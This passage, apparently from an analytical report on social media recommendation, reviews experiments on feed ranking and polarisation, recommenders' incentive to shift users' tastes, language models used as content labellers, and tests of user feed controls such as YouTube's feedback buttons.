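The estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarisation, but we can't tell from the data which ranker was best. Taken together, the rankers lowered the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. That fall would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States, but the effect is still tiny. If the index followed a bell curve, a random person with one of the new rankers would be less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time.

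The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If a treatment did nothing and the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The effect on polarisation only just passed it, so it would not be very convincing on its own. The similar result on X makes it more credible. We can't directly compare the sizes of the two effects, though, because the 2.11 degrees measures warmth towards the other party and the 1.5 degrees measures the gap between the two parties.

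Time spent on the platforms fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The paper's title claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is true of X but not of the other two. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, most clearly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the rankers may have needed more testing with users, or that seeing more news about the other party is unpleasant. The new rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

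### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one. The experiment began in the summer of 2023, and users were paid to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

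| Effect in standard deviations | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Affective polarisation and party loyalty | No effect | No effect |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | No significant effect |

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. It showed fewer posts by news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

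The researchers attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Someone who discovers an activist through the algorithm may follow that account and will then see its posts in a chronological feed too. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than among those who had never switched. This may explain why replacing Facebook's and Instagram's ranked feeds with chronological ones in 2020 reduced use but had no detectable effect on political attitudes. By then, people may already have followed accounts they found through the algorithm.

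The explanation is plausible but incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not measure everything that might affect how people respond. A lack of data does not explain why they found no effect from switching the algorithm off, because that comparison included more than three times as many people as the one for switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm has persistent effects, but they did not test this by switching it on for people, switching it off again and surveying them later. Even if the effects persist, people may be responding to posts they still see from accounts they follow, without any change in the kind of post they like.

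### When changing tastes pays

A recommender that maximises only the next response does best by matching a person's present tastes, but one that maximises satisfaction over months can sometimes do better by changing those tastes. For example, recommendations that fit someone's varied interests might satisfy them 60% of the time. Conspiracy videos might satisfy them only 40% of the time at first, but 80% of the time once they had watched 20 and acquired a taste for them.

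| Recommendations so far | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying ones if the system follows present tastes | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| Satisfying ones if it shows conspiracy videos throughout | 8 | 24 | 72 |

After 40 recommendations, changing the person's tastes starts to benefit the system. The system could end up doing this even if people answered every satisfaction survey honestly and no employee intended it. It would only have to learn from its data that people who watch many of these videos later become easier to satisfy. Honest survey answers therefore don't prevent this problem, although they do protect against clickbait.

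Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They propose training a model on records of past use to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. Designers would then penalise the recommender for predicted changes that go beyond those they consider safe, such as the changes that would happen without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still produced engagement.

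The hard part is deciding what counts as safe. A platform's recommender may already have influenced the preferences of the people in its records, so designers have to estimate what would have happened without it. A rule that penalises every departure from that estimate would also discourage welcome changes, such as when someone comes to love opera through recommendations and is glad of it. If designers instead ask people afterwards whether they approve of a change, the answers will depend on the tastes that the system produced.

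Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern study a simpler model in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022). A person's taste and each item are lists of numbers, scaled so that the squares in each list add up to 1. The sum of their term-by-term products is the affinity, or how much the person likes the item. Consuming an item moves the taste towards it if the affinity is positive and away from it if the affinity is negative:

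new taste = taste + η × affinity × item, rescaled to the original length

where η sets how fast tastes change. Suppose someone's taste is 0.8 for sport and 0.6 for politics, and η is 0.5. The affinity for a purely political video is 0.6. After one such video it is about 0.75, after two it is 0.86, and with repetition it approaches 1. A recommender could do the same with sport.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that in this model, many simple recommenders please the user nearly as well as the best possible one, because the user's tastes shift toward what is recommended. High satisfaction after a year would then be poor evidence that the recommender had identified what the user originally wanted.

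They therefore study a different goal, keeping tastes where they are. In the example, showing sport and politics equally often would roughly cancel the two pulls and keep the average affinity at 0.7. With a feed of only sport, it would start at 0.8 and approach 1. A platform that wanted to leave tastes unchanged would therefore have to accept lower satisfaction.

Like the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the model assumes that exposure reinforces interest. The YouTube news experiment does not support rapid reinforcement, since people were no more likely to choose news after two weeks of extra exposure than before. But it is only one test, and few of its participants watched much news.

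### What trials on adults miss

None of these field experiments followed people for long after the ranking returned to normal:

| Study | What it measured | Length of the change | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Choice and expectations | Six months | While it ran |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Recommendations to bots, against people's past choices | 60 videos | During the test |
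| Liu and colleagues | Choice and attitudes | Up to five videos | Straight after viewing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Exposure, engagement and attitudes | Seven days | The next day |
| Yu and colleagues | Exposure, choice and attitudes | Two weeks | Viewing a week later, attitudes at the end |
| Sun and colleagues | Exposure and choice | Five weeks | At the end |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Exposure, accounts followed and attitudes | Seven weeks | At the end |
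| Northwestern University | Exposure, behaviour and perceptions | Eight weeks | While it ran |
| Stray and colleagues | Attitudes and use | Six months | While it ran |

Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough to capture the full effect, because users typically take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. That is a reasonable guide to habits of use, but political feelings may take longer to settle. The fall of 1.5 degrees could be the whole effect, or it could grow with each further year of the new feed, or fade after the election. They call the change sustainable in the sense that a platform could keep the ranker running, which doesn't imply that the effect would last if the ranker were turned off.

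Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments miss creators' responses, because changing a few thousand people's feeds gives creators no reason to post differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted their rankers, because journalists and politicians would adapt and less polarised users would share less polarising posts. Their trial also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. These are good reasons to think the trial understated the effect, but creators could also learn to score well on the classifier, for example by making the same attacks in compassionate language.

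The political experiments also studied only adults, whose average age was about 48 in the YouTube news study and about 50 in the study of X's algorithm. Their interests and loyalties had formed long before the experiments began. Children may be easier to influence. It is also harder to define a safe change for them, because someone who has used a recommender since the age of eight has no adult tastes from before it to serve as a baseline.

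A platform could learn more by ending a year-long holdout experiment with a month in which both groups get the same feed, chosen without using what either group had watched or followed during the test. If the groups still picked different things, the earlier ranking would have changed the people and not only the recommender's record of them. The platform would then need to ask whether people had simply discovered something they already liked, and whether they were glad of the change.

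## Can language models or written instructions take over from ratings?

Large language models can apply written instructions to posts, which may help with both the shortage of ratings and the ambiguity of clicks. A platform can use a model instead of paid raters to label some posts. It can also let users describe what they want in a sentence and use a model to adjust their feed accordingly.

### Guidelines as a prompt

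To replace raters, a company writes its guidelines as a prompt for a language model, with definitions, examples and a list of permitted answers. It then asks people to label a sample of posts, known as a gold set, and rewords the prompt until the model's answers match theirs well enough. The model can then label posts in bulk. Running a large model on every new post is expensive, so the company may train a smaller one on the bulk labels and use that in the live system.

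In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers did. It cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the workers' price. Even at $0.003, labelling 100 million posts a day would cost $300,000 a day, so a cheaper model would still be useful.

A gold set is only useful if the people who label it agree with one another. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, needed to sort YouTube channels into four political and religious topics. Two of them labelled 50 channels per topic separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

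kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 95% of posts are acceptable, a model that calls every post acceptable will agree with the raters 95% of the time, but its kappa will be 0. The two researchers began with kappas of 0.56 to 0.73. They discussed every disagreement, revised their guidelines and labelled the remaining channels. Kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.95 for the political right, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 for the alt-right. Clearer instructions can settle some disagreements but not others. Where people still disagree, a company that reports high agreement between its model and "human raters" has to say which raters it used.

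Most of the figures companies have published concern search. Pinterest's engineers reported in 2025 that a language model trained on human labels gave search results the same score on a five-point scale as a person did about 74% of the time, and came within one point about 92% of the time. The model's extra labels let Pinterest detect relevance changes of 0.25% in its A/B tests, compared with at least 1.3% before. This is a big practical gain because a shortage of human labels is one reason platforms judge launches by clicks.

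Microsoft researchers led by Paul Thomas described a similar method for Bing in 2023. They checked their prompts against the judgements of the searchers who had typed the queries, and found that the model's labels were better than outside contractors' labels. Just paraphrasing a prompt, however, could change its accuracy. Both companies' results come from their own staff. It is also easier to judge whether a page answers a query about carrot cake than whether a video is intolerant.

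Social platforms have disclosed less. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists "how informative a post is" among the predictions behind recommended posts, and describes a signal for that prediction as "purely generated by LLM" (large language model). In October 2025 Elon Musk said that Grok, the language model built by X's sister company, would read every post on X to match posts with users. In the code X has since published, the ranking score is still a sum of predictions of what each viewer will do.

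The best independent evidence comes from trials in which researchers used language models to rerank people's feeds. The experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down on X used a language model to label them, and readers' feelings towards the other party changed as the researchers had expected. The labels were therefore accurate enough, on average, to have an effect. A trial like this can't show how many posts the model mislabelled, which matters to creators because a single error can lose a post its audience.

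### Mistakes that every post shares

Asking one model several times removes much less error than asking several raters, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the errors in n labels have a correlation of r with one another, averaging them is worth:

number of independent labels = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide as much information as five independent raters, while nine answers from one model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, provide only as much as 1.2. If one contractor in twenty marks down posts in African American English, the others will usually outvote that person. But if a platform's only model does this, all those posts will be shown to fewer people, and the smaller model trained on its labels will mark them down too.

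The model picks up some of these mistakes from the raters it replaces, because the company rewords the prompt until the model's ratings match the ones people gave in the gold set. If those people were all contractors in one country, the model would apply that country's standard of offensiveness to every other country, as with older classifiers.

Average accuracy can also hide weak performance in smaller languages. Suppose 90% of posts are in English and the model labels 92% of them correctly, but it labels only 70% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is still about 90%. To estimate accuracy to within two percentage points, a company needs about 860 human-labelled posts if the model is right 90% of the time, and about 2,000 if it is right 70% of the time. Each language needs its own sample, and the largest samples are needed for the languages the model labels least accurately, which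 are often those in which the company employs the fewest raters.

Companies therefore still need human labels, but they can use them more efficiently. Suppose a model marks 12% of a million posts as misleading. People then check a random 1,000 of those posts and mark 9% as misleading, while the model marks 12.4% of the same 1,000. The model overstates the rate by 3.4 points, so the corrected estimate for the million is 8.6%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects the average, which is what a company needs to judge a change to its ranking. It doesn't show which labels are wrong, so creators still need a way to appeal to a person.

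Paid raters follow instructions that managers write, but they can notice a bad one and tell reporters, as YouTube's raters did in 2017. A language model following the same instruction might have given disturbing cartoons the highest quality rating millions of times without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Replacing raters with a model concentrates influence in the few employees who write the prompt and choose the gold set. Publishing the prompt and how closely the model agrees with people in each language would restore some of the lost scrutiny.

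### Telling the feed what to show

Users once decided much of what they saw by choosing whom to follow. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, the main feed on every major app now mostly shows posts from accounts that people never chose to follow. Letting users describe in writing what they want to see could give them back some of that control.

Instagram introduced a control called Your Algorithm for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to its main feed and Explore page in June 2026, according to Сизов (2026), in *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* ("Facebook gives users more control over their algorithm"). It lists the topics Instagram has inferred that a user likes, and the user can add or remove topics. Language models write the list by examining clusters of related content and giving each cluster a readable name, according to Particle.news'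 *Instagram Lets Users Edit Topics That Shape Their Main Feed*. A user who removes "disasters" therefore relies on how a model matches posts to that name.

Facebook followed on 13 October 2026. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can edit a similar list or type what they want into a chatbot. Facebook may also ask for reasons when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested". Meta introduced these buttons as "Show more" and "Show less" in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Facebook says the feed responds immediately.

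The company combines these requests with behavioural data. When someone adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can make a request in a public post addressed to "Dear Algo", and Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says the request changes their feed for three days.

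Meta also had to combine requests with behaviour when it introduced its buttons in 2022. The data were sparse, as with survey answers, so Meta (2022) trained a model to predict what people would ask for. Meta also found that requests could conflict with behaviour, because some users liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it.

X follows some user instructions strictly and treats others as one signal among several. Muting a keyword removes every post that contains it, but tapping "not interested" only lowers the scores of posts that the system predicts the user would also mark that way. Such a post can still appear if the system predicts enough likes and replies. In October 2026 Musk announced two changes to the ranking, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. But X's newest code still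 includes weights for likes and "not interested" taps.

All of this comes from the companies or from reporters relaying their announcements. There appears to be no independent test of the written controls on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. The closest evidence is two 2022 audits of YouTube's older buttons.

### Do the buttons work?

Liu and colleagues tested YouTube with 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. The researchers then had it repeat one action 40 times, such as clicking "Not interested" on a recommended video, to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. If no suitable video was on the home page, the account refreshed the page instead. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the home page and beside a video, both before and after this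 step.

"Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the home page recommendations on the unwanted topic. For example, the share of recommendations about antitheism fell from 42% to 2%. When accounts only refreshed the page, the share rose slightly. "Don't recommend channel" almost always removed the chosen channels, but videos on the same topic from other channels remained.

No button significantly changed the recommendations beside a video, but the accounts always opened a video on the unwanted topic to measure this. Someone who opens a video about antitheism may expect to see similar videos next to it, so the result is weaker evidence against the buttons than it seems.

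Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports an experiment with real people who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned them to five groups. In four, pressing the button secretly sent YouTube one of its own four feedback signals, and in the fifth, the control group, it sent nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each containing one video that a person had rejected and one that YouTube recommended afterwards. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. A model trained on these judgements classified the remaining pairs.

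Even the best button prevented less than half of the bad recommendations. The table shows Mozilla's figures beside those of Liu and colleagues, who also surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers by age and sex to match YouTube's adult US users.

| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Users' rating out of 5 | Topic removed from home page, automated accounts | Bad recommendations prevented, real people |
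|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 | 88% | 11% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 | 77% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 | 45% | 12% |

The third and fourth columns cover only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations. The ratings come only from those who had used the button.

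The audits' results differ most for "Not interested", probably largely because the audits were designed differently. The automated accounts had almost no history beyond 40 videos on one topic. They pressed the button repeatedly, then watched nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers had their own viewing histories, could reject a single video on any subject, and kept using YouTube. As Liu and colleagues point out, some may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected. The audit of automated accounts therefore shows what the button can do when viewing behaviour doesn't contradict it, while Mozilla's test better reflects ordinary use.

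The survey fits Mozilla's results better. Users rated "Don't recommend channel" highest and deleting from history second, the same order as in the test on real people. But Mozilla's volunteers were probably unusually unhappy with their recommendations, and the study with automated accounts tested each button only five times per topic.

Mozilla concludes that YouTube isn't very interested in what its users want, but the experiment can't show a motive. YouTube responded at the time that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This may justify a default setting, but it is a weak reason to overrule an adult who has asked not to see something.

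The more serious problem is that 44% of people in the survey didn't know "Not interested" existed. Better design can make it easier for those who do know to give feedback. People with Mozilla's one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who had only YouTube's menus. A few very active people made that difference statistically uncertain, but without them the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. The extra button had no significant effect on how much people watched.

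Writing a request is easier than searching through menus for the right setting, and it lets people make distinctions that no button allows, but they still have to find the text box.

### When a request and a click conflict

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. The person can now ask for less of it. What should the feed do if they later click on one more article?

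If the system treats the request as one more signal that fades, the topic can return without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a feed shows a topic whenever this total is above zero:

interest = behaviour + request × ½^(days/7)

Past viewing gives the illness a behaviour score of 1. The user's request to see less of it counts for −4 at first, −2 after a week and −1 after two, so the total rises from −3 to −1 and then to zero. If a few clicks raise the behaviour score to 2, the topic is back after one week. The user never withdrew the request in either case.

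A later click might mean the person has changed their mind, or it might reflect brief curiosity about a headline or the kind of impulse the request was meant to guard against. Behavioural data can't easily distinguish these. Requests have the same weakness as the "ideal" answers in surveys, since people may ask for things they won't choose to read.

Requests to remove something deserve more protection than requests to add something. A platform does little harm by letting a request for opera fade if the person keeps skipping it, but a single click shouldn't bring back diet videos for someone recovering from an eating disorder who asked not to see them. Trattner similarly argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" can adapt to behaviour. Platforms often leave this distinction vague. TikTok, for example, says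 that its topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely.

A permanent ban on a topic also keeps the system from getting evidence that the person's interest has returned. An end date would help. If someone has asked for fewer disaster videos and then watches six in a week, the app could also ask whether they still want the limit. Facebook already asks follow-up questions about individual posts, so this would be a small addition.

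As Trattner notes, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children go further and recommend feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

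Researchers could repeat the YouTube audit with typed requests to measure whether a request or later viewing has more influence on recommendations. All the automated accounts would ask YouTube to stop recommending a topic. Half would then watch nothing, and the other half would occasionally watch a video about that topic. Comparing the groups would show how much viewing it takes to override a request, and repeating the measurement each week would show how long the request lasts.

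### Whose words count

Written controls move some influence to users, but the company still decides how to interpret a request, how much weight to give it and when it expires. It also has good reasons to refuse some requests. For example, asking for videos about extreme fasting shouldn't switch off a demotion that is based on medical advice.

The controls can also give some users influence over others. On Threads, people can repost someone else's "Dear Algo" request to apply it to their own feed. If 100,000 followers copy a celebrity's request, the celebrity influences what they all see for three days. The followers have chosen this and can read the request, whereas most people can't read the instructions given to raters or models. But because requests are public, people may ask for what makes them look good.

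Most users will probably never write a request, so the default ranking matters more than the text box. That ranking will continue to depend on behaviour and quality labels. If language models produce more of those labels, the prompt given to the models, which users can't see, may affect their feeds more than any request they could write.
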